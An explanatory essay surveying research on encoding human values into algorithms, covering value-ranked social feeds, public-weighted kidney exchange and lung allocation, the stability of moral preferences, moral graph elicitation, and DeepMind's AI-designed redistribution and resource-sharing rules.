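In two experiments, American Twitter users saw two versions of their own feed side by side and had to pick the one ranked by values. In the first, with 141 people, the ranked feed promoted one value that the person held strongly, and people picked correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the values themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider picked correctly 73% of the time, and those who changed several about 62%. A feed can thus visibly reflect one value, but the effect of several at once is harder to recognise, even for the person who chose them.

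Among the 47 people who could use all the sliders, most chose weights that fitted their answers to a values questionnaire. Their original feeds contained much more pleasure and novelty than caring or tolerance. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between ranking by engagement and ranking by values, and conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. This conclusion is a little too strong, since a random order would also be uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. The experiments didn't test whether people would enjoy the new feed more or keep using it.

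### Five ranking systems for six months

The largest test so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking systems, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied them to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, and 9,386 Americans took part. Each person had the normal ranking or one of these:

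- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that break political stereotypes, such as liberals who take a typically conservative view.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
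- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. This was partly because participants felt cooler towards their own party, which some people would not consider an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

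The polarization result is significant only at the 5% level, fairly modest evidence in a study with ten main outcomes. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but many removed it within a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. The estimates for all five systems point in the same direction, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the change small but argues that it compares well with the most similar earlier experiments.

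People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Time fell on two of the three platforms, so the title of the team's post slightly overstates the result. The increase on X is still surprising, because if X's ranking already maximised the time people spend there, outsiders with a browser extension should not have been able to increase it while also making people less hostile. X may be aiming at something other than time, or its formula may not be very good. Either way, a platform can't assume that its current ranking is the most profitable one.

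Feeds that were better for society were not always better for users. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, such as fewer meaningful connections or more things that affected them negatively. This decline came mainly from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes feeds. Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, but it worsened people's experience and didn't improve their knowledge of the news. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic feed seems the most promising, because it reduced polarization by nearly as much (0.042) and had no significant effect on experience.

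A smaller experiment on Bluesky also found little conflict between what users enjoy and a less hostile feed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week comparison of three feeds among 2,000 Democrats and Republicans. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave lower rank to people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform. Bluesky users can already choose between feeds, so they may be more open to an unusual ranking than Facebook users.

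### Why the 2020 election studies found so little

These results seem to conflict with well-known experiments that researchers ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, cut down on reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political ads. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization, and they had little effect on other political attitudes.

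One likely reason is that the changes were broad. A chronological feed removes ranking from every post and doesn't specifically demote hostile ones. In the 2020 study, it increased the amount of political content people saw. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, moved only the posts they expected to polarize readers. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had also temporarily changed its normal feed around the election, so the comparison group may not have had the usual engagement ranking.

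The two sets of results are also closer than they look, because the later experiments found changes of about two points out of 100, which most people would call little change in attitudes. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed's ranking has a real but small effect on how people feel about the other party over a few days or months. A new formula will not end polarization, but a platform can apply one to every user at once for years, unlike a workshop or a conversation with a member of the other party.

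### What creators would do

The experiments don't measure how creators would respond to a new ranking formula, which could be the most important effect. Creators had no reason to change what they post when only a few thousand people had a different feed, but they would have one if a whole platform changed its formula.

Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the benefits, because politicians and journalists would gain by being more constructive. There is some evidence for that. When another browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, users' own posts became less toxic. They also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. The Polish party's shift to negative posts suggests that professionals also respond to incentives, and they might post less negatively if the incentives shifted back.

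But creators would respond to the score, which is only a proxy for the value. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance, then found that their nuance classifier mostly measured comment length and removed it. If they had used it on a live platform, people would have learned to write longer comments.

In the example with posts A and B, suppose A's author rewrites the insult in polite language. If it still provokes as many replies and the classifier now rates it +1, its score rises from 0.55 to 1.55, well above the score of the friend's good news. A language model can do this in seconds, and El and Zou's experiments show how easily someone could train one to win a particular audience's approval. Goodhart's law would apply to the value score too, so a platform would have to keep checking it against human judgment.

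### Who sets the weights

Many people will object that a platform that ranks posts by values is choosing their values for them. Using a formula to make people warmer towards the other party is a deliberate attempt to influence their political feelings. Some anger is justified, too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which platforms mistook minority groups' posts about racism for hate speech, and a filter for moral outrage could make the same mistake. An authoritarian government could use the same tools to promote obedience.

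Defenders of value ranking reply that no neutral feed exists. Engagement ranking already favours pleasure and novelty, and the 2023 experiment suggests that X's version moved people's opinions without anyone announcing that it would. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Stanford HAI argues that platforms should at least state the values in their formulas, so that people can argue about them. The lack of a neutral feed answers the objection that value ranking brings values into a neutral system, but it doesn't show that the platform should choose those values.

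Letting users set the weights avoids much of this problem, and the slider experiments suggest that people can do it, at least for one value at a time. But as the Stanford researchers note, very few users change default settings, so somebody still has to choose the defaults. User control also does little about externalities. Someone who enjoys insults aimed at the other party can turn up the hostility, and part of the harm falls on other people.

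A reasonable compromise might be to give users control over values that mainly affect them, such as how much novelty they want, and to set a common default for values that affect everyone, such as support for violence. It would often be hard to separate the two. Stanford HAI suggests deciding such questions through both democratic participation and a bill of rights.

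## Studies that ask people what an allocation rule should value

Organ transplantation is a good test case for the democratic half of that suggestion. Organs are scarce, patients can't bid for them, and a computer program often ranks the candidates or matches them with donors. Someone has to decide which patients the program should prioritize. Several research teams have asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients and turned the answers into weights that a program can use.

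### Why a kidney exchange has ties

Suppose Maria needs a kidney and her husband wants to give her one, but she has blood type A and he has type B, so she joins a kidney exchange. Tom and Raj both have type B, and each has a donor with type A. Maria and her husband could swap with either pair. For example, her husband could give a kidney to Tom while Tom's donor gives one to Maria. This is a *cycle* of two pairs. Longer cycles also work, but exchanges usually allow at most two to four pairs, because all the operations have to take place at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

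In a kidney exchange, Maria's husband could give his kidney to Raj or to another patient. Two patients get a transplant either way, so a program that maximises the number of transplants scores both options equally. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) points out that the choice then depends on details of the software. The American exchange gives some patients priority, but a committee sets the weights in what the researchers call an ad hoc way. They propose breaking ties with weights that come from the public.

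The weights apply only to ties. If one solution gives kidneys to three patients and another to two, the program always picks the first, whoever the patients are.

### From choices to weights

The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up most often as something to consider (80 mentions for, 10 against). Health problems linked to behaviour, such as diet or drug use, came second (53 to 5) and other health problems third (44 to 9). Having dependents came fourth (18 to 5), and the researchers dropped it and every less popular attribute.

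They then reduced each remaining attribute to two options, which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people each chose, for all 28 pairs, which patient should get the only kidney.

To turn these 8,092 choices into weights, the researchers used the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each kind of patient a score p, such that

chance that someone chooses A over B = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

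Suppose we ask 100 people to choose between each pair of three patients, and 63 choose A over B, 58 choose B over C, and 72 choose A over C. The first result suggests that A's score should be 63/37, or 1.70, times B's. The second suggests that B's score should be 58/42, or 1.38, times C's. Together they imply that A's score is 2.35 times C's, so about 70 people should choose A over C. In fact 72 did, so no scores fit all three results exactly. The model uses the scores that fit best, which are 1 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C.

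The real survey produced these scores:

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
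| 70 | 5 a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking lowered an otherwise healthy 30-year-old's score almost as much as being 70 instead of 30 would have. The choices don't show why. Respondents may have thought that heavy drinkers would benefit less from a kidney, or that they deserved it less. A policymaker might well accept the first reason and reject the second.

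The scores also measure how many people agree, not how strongly they feel. A score of 1 against 0.236 means that about 81% of people would choose the first patient, not that saving the first patient is four times as important.

### Who gained and who lost

The adapted program runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second picks the solution with the highest total score among those that achieve that number.

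Freedman and colleagues compared this program with the standard one in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of pairs. The standard program matched all eight kinds of patient at roughly that rate. The weighted program matched patients in the top row of the table nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row.

Nearly all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match, those with a type O patient or a type AB donor. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient, so these pairs compete for few matches. Other pairs usually find a match whatever weight the rule gives them. A 70-year-old who drank heavily would therefore be much less likely to get a match under the new rule if he had type O blood, but probably only slightly less likely if he had type AB. Nobody in the survey asked for that difference,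 and it is hard to see why anyone would want it.

The researchers also tried weights that kept the same order but were almost equal, falling only from 1 to 0.993. The results barely changed, which is reassuring because the sizes of the scores were hard to justify.

But this may not hold for other rules. Suppose one solution saves one patient from the top row and one from the bottom, while another saves two from the second row. The first solution scores higher with the original scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher with the nearly equal weights, 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases apparently had little influence in the simulation.

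Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Age would need more than two values, and the people making the judgements would need expert advice, for example about the prognosis after skin cancer. Patients, donors and surgeons should also have a say.

### Making room for disagreement

With a single set of weights, the program settles every tie between the same two kinds of patient in the same way. According to the scores, about 60% of people would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker with no other health problems over the 70-year-old who rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy. The program would choose the 30-year-old every time, even though about 40% of people would choose the 70-year-old.

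A follow-up, *Aligning With Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), lets the weights vary. It estimates how much respondents differ in the importance they give to age, drinking and cancer. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from that range of opinion. It uses them to rank the patients who could receive that pair's kidney, so less common views also decide some ties.

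Freedman ranked the eight kinds of patient from 1 (most preferred) to 8 under each set of weights drawn. In a typical simulation, the patients who received kidneys had an average rank of 3.24, compared with 3.66 with a single set of weights and 4.06 with no weights. All three programs matched about 62% of patients.

This test favours the new method because it scores the program against the same randomly drawn preferences that the program is designed to satisfy. It doesn't show that respondents would prefer such a program. A lottery is a familiar way to settle a close case, and always following the majority gives the minority no influence, though some might object that a patient's chances would depend on whose opinion the computer happened to draw.

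### Lungs and food donations

Until 2023, the American system for allocating donor lungs sorted candidates into ordered groups, starting with those who had the donor's blood type and were within 250 miles of the donor's hospital. A medical score decided the order only within each group, as *Identical versus compatible blood typing* explains. A moderately ill patient 240 miles away could therefore come before a dying patient 260 miles away.

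In March 2023 the United States switched to a *composite allocation score*. *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent* lists its main factors as medical urgency, expected benefit after the transplant, biological disadvantages and how efficiently the organ can reach the patient. Distance now affects a patient's points but no longer puts the patient in a lower group.

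These goals can conflict, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes for the earlier medical score. Giving more lungs to the sickest patients may prevent deaths on the waiting list, but those patients may not live as long after the transplant. Medical evidence can help predict both effects, but it can't determine how much each should count.

While designing the score, the national transplant network invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the goals in pairs. The exercise resembled the kidney survey, except that people judged goals instead of imaginary patients.

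In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) applied a statistical model of choice to records of how the old system had ranked candidates. This kind of analysis can reveal the priorities implicit in existing rules, while asking the public can indicate what people think the priorities should be. A committee set the final weights, informed by the public's answers.

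The number of transplants has risen since then. In 2022, 3,161 people joined the waiting list and there were 2,743 lung transplants. For 2024, *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports 3,710 new candidates and 3,340 transplants. If both sources count in the same way, transplants rose by 22%, and the number of transplants per 100 new candidates rose from about 87 to 90.

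The new score probably contributed little to the increase in transplants. Transplants were already increasing after the pandemic, and their number depends mostly on the supply of donor lungs. A score mainly affects who gets those lungs. Early national studies suggest that access improved for some groups the old rules disadvantaged, including patients who need more than one organ.

Another aim was to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Nearly 1,000 people were still waiting after the transplants of 2024, but that figure doesn't measure deaths. The whole country switched to the new rules at once, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many people would have died under the old ones.

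Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave the people affected a more direct role in WeBuildAI (2019), in which a food-donation service's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built its matching rule. They made models of their own priorities, such as how to weigh a short drive against greater need, and the models then voted on where donations should go. These participants know the work far better than an online respondent knows transplant medicine, but they also have interests of their own, and somebody has to decide how much each party's vote counts.

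### The same question next week

All these methods assume that someone who chooses patient A today would also choose patient A next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by showing people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They varied the order of the patients and attributes to make repeated cases harder to recognise.

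In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, answers to clear cases were more than 99% stable. On cases where respondents disagreed with each other, they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often in cases with more trade-offs. More than 1,200 people had passed the attention checks, but most completed fewer than three sessions. Those who stayed may have been more careful than average, so the general public's answers could be less stable.

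Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. In one of the controversial cases, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on their unusual answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. Their answers were least stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. This makes a person's weights harder to learn, because close cases provide the most information about how the person weighs one attribute against another.

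Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. By this measure, people differ from themselves across sessions almost as much as they differ from other people, but about half of the apparent inconsistency could come from the method. Sixty answers are too few to identify a rule exactly, so even simulated people who followed a fixed rule agreed with themselves only 89% of the time.

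People who switch between two patients may also consider them equally deserving. In that case their view is stable, and choosing by coin toss would respect it. Boerstler and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that the patients themselves care about the result.

Pooling many people's answers helps too. Suppose 60% of people really prefer A to B, but everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. A survey would then find 57% support for A (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 15%), which is a smaller majority but still a majority. Only the order of the scores mattered much in the kidney simulation, so random switching would probably have done little harm there.

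Instability does more harm to models of individuals, which someone might want for a personal AI agent or a doctor's decision aid. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by stability. Their models' error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, and the least stable group's error rate mostly rose over time.

Pooling also can't remove a change that many people make in the same direction. About half of the participants tended to rely on fewer attributes in later sessions. A researcher can't tell from these choices whether the participants had worked out what mattered to them, in which case a program should follow their later answers, or were tired, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide.

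Both possibilities have technical remedies. Some methods give more weight to recent choices, while others treat changes as noise. To pick the right one, a designer would need to know why people changed their minds.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) added a measure of stability to models that predict kidney allocation choices. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points at best and fell by 0.7 at worst, so this doesn't help much. Repeating the difficult questions on different days and asking people for their reasons seem more promising, though both take more of the respondents' time.

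### Who chooses the attributes

Respondents can weigh only the attributes that the survey includes. Freedman and colleagues did better than most by letting the public suggest attributes. But they acknowledge that their instructions mentioned age as an example, and age then ranked first.

The cut-off also excluded criminal records from the kidney survey, because only 9 of the 100 people said that a policy should consider them. Keswani and colleagues included past violent crimes among their eight attributes. If respondents took these crimes into account, a model of their choices will give crime some weight, even though few people in the earlier survey had brought it up themselves.

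Age was kept after the first stage, despite the 10 people who said that a policy ought not to consider it. Anyone in the second survey who shared their view could only ignore age when choosing, and the program would still have used the age weight that came from everyone else's answers.

### Asking what people pay attention to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces *moral graph elicitation*, which uses open interviews instead of a fixed list of attributes. A chatbot asks people how an AI system should respond to a difficult request. The method defines values as the criteria people use when they choose, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, if you want a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, it has to be open, but you don't care about that for its own sake. You may care whether the place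 allows an intimate conversation, and only that criterion counts as a value.

The method works as follows:

1. The chatbot shows a participant a request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what matters in responding to it.
2. It sums up the participant's answer on a *values card*.
3. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation.
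4. Their judgements form a *moral graph*, which links each value to those that people consider wiser.

One card for the abortion request is about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another is about helping her find wiser, more experienced people in her life. The slogans "pro-choice" and "follow the religious leader" conflict, but a single reply could satisfy both cards.

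Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these people as experts in advance.

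These figures are high for such divisive topics, but they measure satisfaction with the process. Some people may feel well represented because a friendly chatbot has put their thoughts into good prose. The chatbot's wording could also affect what they endorse, much as a researcher's list of attributes can. The team didn't train a model on the graph, leaving that for later work, so the results don't show that an AI system trained on it would behave better.

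A kidney program would also need more than this approach, because a kidney can go to only one patient, while one reply can respect several values. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that their approach is less suitable for situations that are fundamentally win-lose. It could still improve the earlier stages of a kidney study. For example, an interview could show whether people give heavy drinkers lower priority because they expect drinkers to benefit less or because they blame them. Proposals for structured models of value also try to capture this distinction.

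### Several sets of values in one society

Boerstler and colleagues warn that pooling can dilute minority opinions in a diverse population. Some recent methods therefore look for several sets of values instead of one.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were saving time, saving money and comfort.

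A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the choices and gave practically all the weight to comfort. Three sets matched 84.5%. About 262 travellers mainly wanted comfort, 88 wanted to save time and 38 wanted to save money. The second group had more business travellers, and the third had lower incomes on average. A railway that planned for the single set of weights would ignore fares, although they were the main concern of about a tenth of its passengers.

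The gain in accuracy is modest, and extra groups usually improve a model's fit anyway. Comfort's large role may also be partly artificial. When one route had fewer changes but less frequent trains, the researchers let the model determine which was more comfortable. This happened in 28% of cases, and the model may have attributed to comfort some choices that people made for other reasons. Because the researchers chose the three values, the model also could not identify a concern for safety, for example, as a separate value.

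In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) group people by how far they are willing to move from their own values. They used data from 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy in 2020. Their preferred version of the method found eight groups. An average would hide the conflict between one group, whose favourite option was for the municipality to become a sustainable energy provider for the whole country, and another, which liked that option least.

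However, the participants had not said how far they would compromise. The researchers set the limits from the distances between people's values. The strictest limit produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and the loosest produced one group. Someone could therefore choose a limit that makes a society look more united or more divided than it is.

Identifying the groups also doesn't settle whose values the municipality should follow. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas, which might work if people with similar values live near each other. But some policies, such as becoming the country's energy provider, can't be adopted for only one group of residents. A vote is the obvious way to decide, and people might make a better-informed choice if they first lived under the competing rules for a while.

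## Experiments in which AI designs the rules and people or stated values judge them

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, using an online investment game. People tried out two competing rules, one designed by an AI system, and then voted on them.

### Four players and a common fund

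Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, puts any number of them into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. In the most unequal version, one player receives 10 coins each round and the other three receive 2 each.

The researchers started with three simple rules. *Equal shares* gives everyone the same amount. *Proportional shares* gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The *fraction rule* pays players according to the fraction of their coins they give, so giving 1 coin out of 2 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10.

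If everyone gives half, the fund receives 8 coins and grows to 12.8. The table shows what players get back, and what they end the round with if they give half or if they alone give nothing.

| Rule | Payout to rich player | Payout to each poor player | Rich player ends with (half / nothing) | Poor player ends with (half / nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3.2 | 3.2 | 8.2 / 11.2 | 4.2 / 4.8 |
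| Proportional shares | 8.0 | 1.6 | 13.0 / 10.0 | 2.6 / 2.0 |
| Fraction rule | 3.2 | 3.2 | 8.2 / 10.0 | 4.2 / 2.0 |

Under equal shares, everybody does better by giving nothing. Proportional shares reward giving, but the rich player still ends up with five times as much as each of the others. The fraction rule gives poor players a strong reason to contribute, but the rich player, whose coins the fund needs most, does better by keeping them.

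People behaved roughly as expected from these numbers. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose under proportional shares. Under the fraction rule, poor players quickly learned to give more, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues then trained an AI system to find a rule that people would vote for. Practising on real people would have taken too long and cost too much, so they built simulated ones:

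1. They used about 4,000 records from earlier games to train neural networks that imitate human players. Each network predicts what one player will contribute next, given what everyone has contributed and received.
2. They gave the simulated players a way to vote. In early tests, people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they started with. The chance of voting for rule A over rule B was therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × d)), where d is how much more the player received under A over the whole game, as a multiple of the player's coins per round. If d is 1, the chance is about 80%.
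3. They ran a tournament among many simple rules, which the fraction rule won. The AI system then adjusted its own rule, by reinforcement learning, to win as many simulated votes as possible against the fraction rule.
4. They recruited new people, who played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, in random order, and then voted. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

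After the vote, the group played a few more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against proportional shares and 54.5% against the fraction rule. Its share against the fraction rule varied a lot with the starting coins. It won 64.5% when all four players started with 10 coins, but 47.4% when the poor players started with only 2 or 4, which the researchers describe as no reliable difference between the two rules.

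That description may be a little generous. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), reports the two settings separately. The AI's rule won 51.8% of votes when the poor players had 4 coins but only 43.5% when they had 2. The published significance test was one-sided, so it could show only whether the AI's rule was more popular, not whether it was less popular. The most unequal setting had 372 votes, enough to suggest that players there may well have preferred the fraction rule.

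Across the four unequal settings, the AI's rule got 711 of 1,396 votes, or 51%. It therefore beat the fraction rule most clearly when players started as equals, in which case the fraction rule is the same as proportional shares.

### Why the learned rule was popular

The AI's rule resembled the fraction rule but was harsher on players who gave little. If the rich player gave 2 of 10 coins while the others gave half of theirs, the fraction rule would return about 0.9 coins to the rich player. The AI's rule returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. It helped players who started with less and penalized *free riders*, who benefit from other people's contributions while giving little themselves.

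The researchers trained a second rule without human data, using simulated players that adjusted their contributions to earn more money, as standard economic theory predicts. In unequal games, this rule paid mostly the three poor players, who had most of the votes. But when real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off, including the poor players. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. When players started with equal coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

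In *The AI Economist*, a 2020 paper by Stephan Zheng and colleagues that Koster and colleagues cite, an AI planner sets taxes for simulated workers, who learn how to earn more. The planner is meant to promote both equality and productivity. This approach needs no records of human behaviour, but the researchers have to decide how to combine the two aims, whereas in Democratic AI, voters choose the aim.

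Language models could make such simulated workers more lifelike, but someone would still have to check them against real people. For example, a planner that tested deferred acceptance on the AI agents from the school-matching experiments would have greatly overestimated how often people report their preferences honestly.

A rule tuned to how people behave may stop working if AI agents take over bidding or selling on a platform, because the agents may be quicker than people were to find whatever behavior the rule rewards too much.

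### Human referees

Koster and colleagues also tested whether the AI's rule, which had beaten three textbook formulas, could beat human referees. They recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. A new group of people then played one game with a human referee and one with the AI's rule, in the setting where the poor players had 4 coins.

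The AI's rule won 62.4% of the votes. Human referees tied payouts less closely to what people had contributed. They were more reluctant to give the rich player very little, and they didn't reward poor players enough for contributing a large share of the little they had. The referees had the advantage that they could remember earlier rounds, while the AI's rule used only the current one.

However, the human referees trained on only three full games and a short refresher, while the AI system trained on roughly five million simulated games. Players also didn't know which referee was human. Koster and colleagues point out that players might have preferred the human referee simply for being human if they had known. A government that replaced officials with a formula could not keep it secret, so any such preference would matter in practice.

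### What a vote measures

People voted after ten rounds under each rule, with money at stake, so their votes are better evidence of what they want than answers about imaginary cases, though still a proxy. In a questionnaire after the vote, players' opinion of which referee would leave them personally better off was by far the best predictor of how they had voted. Their opinions on fairness and cooperation also predicted votes.

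The AI system trained on simulated votes that depended only on payouts. Its reward was therefore a proxy for real votes, which are themselves a proxy for people's values. In the most unequal setting, the simulation predicted that the AI's rule would win 51.3% of votes against the fraction rule, but real people gave it 43.5%. When players had equal coins, the simulation predicted 51.9%, and real people gave it 64.5%. The training still produced a popular rule, but the researchers needed real votes to learn in which settings it was popular.

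Majority voting also allows three players to gang up on the fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a "tyranny of the majority" but argue that it is less acute here, because the disadvantaged inevitably outnumber the advantaged in realistic distributions of income. For other uses, they suggest, but don't test, adding protections for minorities to the AI system's objective, much as the law protects minorities from elected majorities.

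The reply works for a rich minority, but many minorities are poor. The experiment suggests that the rich player was protected by being able to withdraw coins that everybody else needed, which is why the rule that neglected this player failed. A minority with nothing to withdraw would not have this protection. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about people whose work AI has replaced. For such groups, an explicit constraint on the rule seems necessary.

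Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to find promising rules, not to let AI govern. They want elected people to decide whether to adopt the rules. Researchers also choose the rival rules, and a rule can win every election if its rivals are weak.

### A shared resource that can run out

In the investment game, players get new coins every round whatever happened before. But with a fishery or a company's grant budget, people who take too much leave less for the next round. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a pool of 200 units in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*.

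In each round, a manager hands out units from the pool to four players. Each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which holds at most 200. The game lasts 40 rounds unless the pool runs out first.

Equal allocation usually emptied the pool, and only 5% of games ended with all four players still active. Proportional allocation, based on what each player had returned in the previous round, kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so had nothing to return and could never recover.

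The researchers then trained an AI manager on simulated players, this time to maximize the players' total earnings rather than their votes. With real people, it produced about two and a half times the earnings of proportional allocation and much less inequality. It kept 65% of games going, a little over half of them with all four players. It tended to exclude people who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

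This manager is a neural network with a memory of the whole game, and nobody can fully explain its decisions. The researchers therefore wrote a simple rule that imitates its main habits. For a pool of size R, each player receives

w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (proportional share), with w = (R / 200)²²

The large exponent makes the rule almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. Suppose a player returned nothing in the last round. If the pool is full, w is 1 and the player still gets 50 units. At 190 units, w is about 0.32 and the player gets 15, and at 180 only about 4. In simulations, waiting until the pool was nearly full before giving such players more was important, because those who came back with a tiny allocation couldn't contribute much.

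Players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the AI manager, with less inequality. After the researchers retrained the AI manager on more data, players earned more under it than under the simple rule, but again with more inequality. Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more eager to play with it again.

This comparison of the two rules has two weaknesses. The researchers told players how the simple rule worked, but told the others only that the AI manager aimed to maximise everyone's earnings, so some of the preference may be for the explanation. Each player also rated only the manager they had just played with, whereas the voters in the 2022 experiment had tried both. Still, a rule that people can understand has a real advantage over one that nobody can explain.

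The result is also a mild example of designers misspecifying an incentive. They rewarded the AI manager for total earnings, and it learned to raise them. The players seem to have cared about fairness and clarity too, but the reward left these out, and nobody would have noticed the omission from the earnings alone.

People might learn to exploit the AI manager with more practice. In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row, and total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI manager but fell under proportional allocation. This is somewhat reassuring, although three games give people little time to learn.

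### From one pool to a network

Real resources often consist of many overlapping pools, such as the irrigation channels that neighbouring farms share. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the problem to networks of 50 simulated individuals. Each individual is the centre of a local pool that also includes its neighbours. Individuals contribute either to all their pools or to none, and tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Those with too few resources can't contribute.

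Of the familiar rules, equal allocation drove cooperation and resources almost to zero, while proportional allocation kept about half of the individuals cooperating but with severe inequality. In networks where a few individuals have many connections, an AI planner raised cooperation to almost 100% and cut the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, to about 0.3, compared with about 0.65 under proportional allocation.

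The planner achieved that success on networks from its training and over only 200 steps. On new networks and over much longer periods, its results became less stable. On two of the four network types, its early gains in cooperation later shrank while inequality rose.

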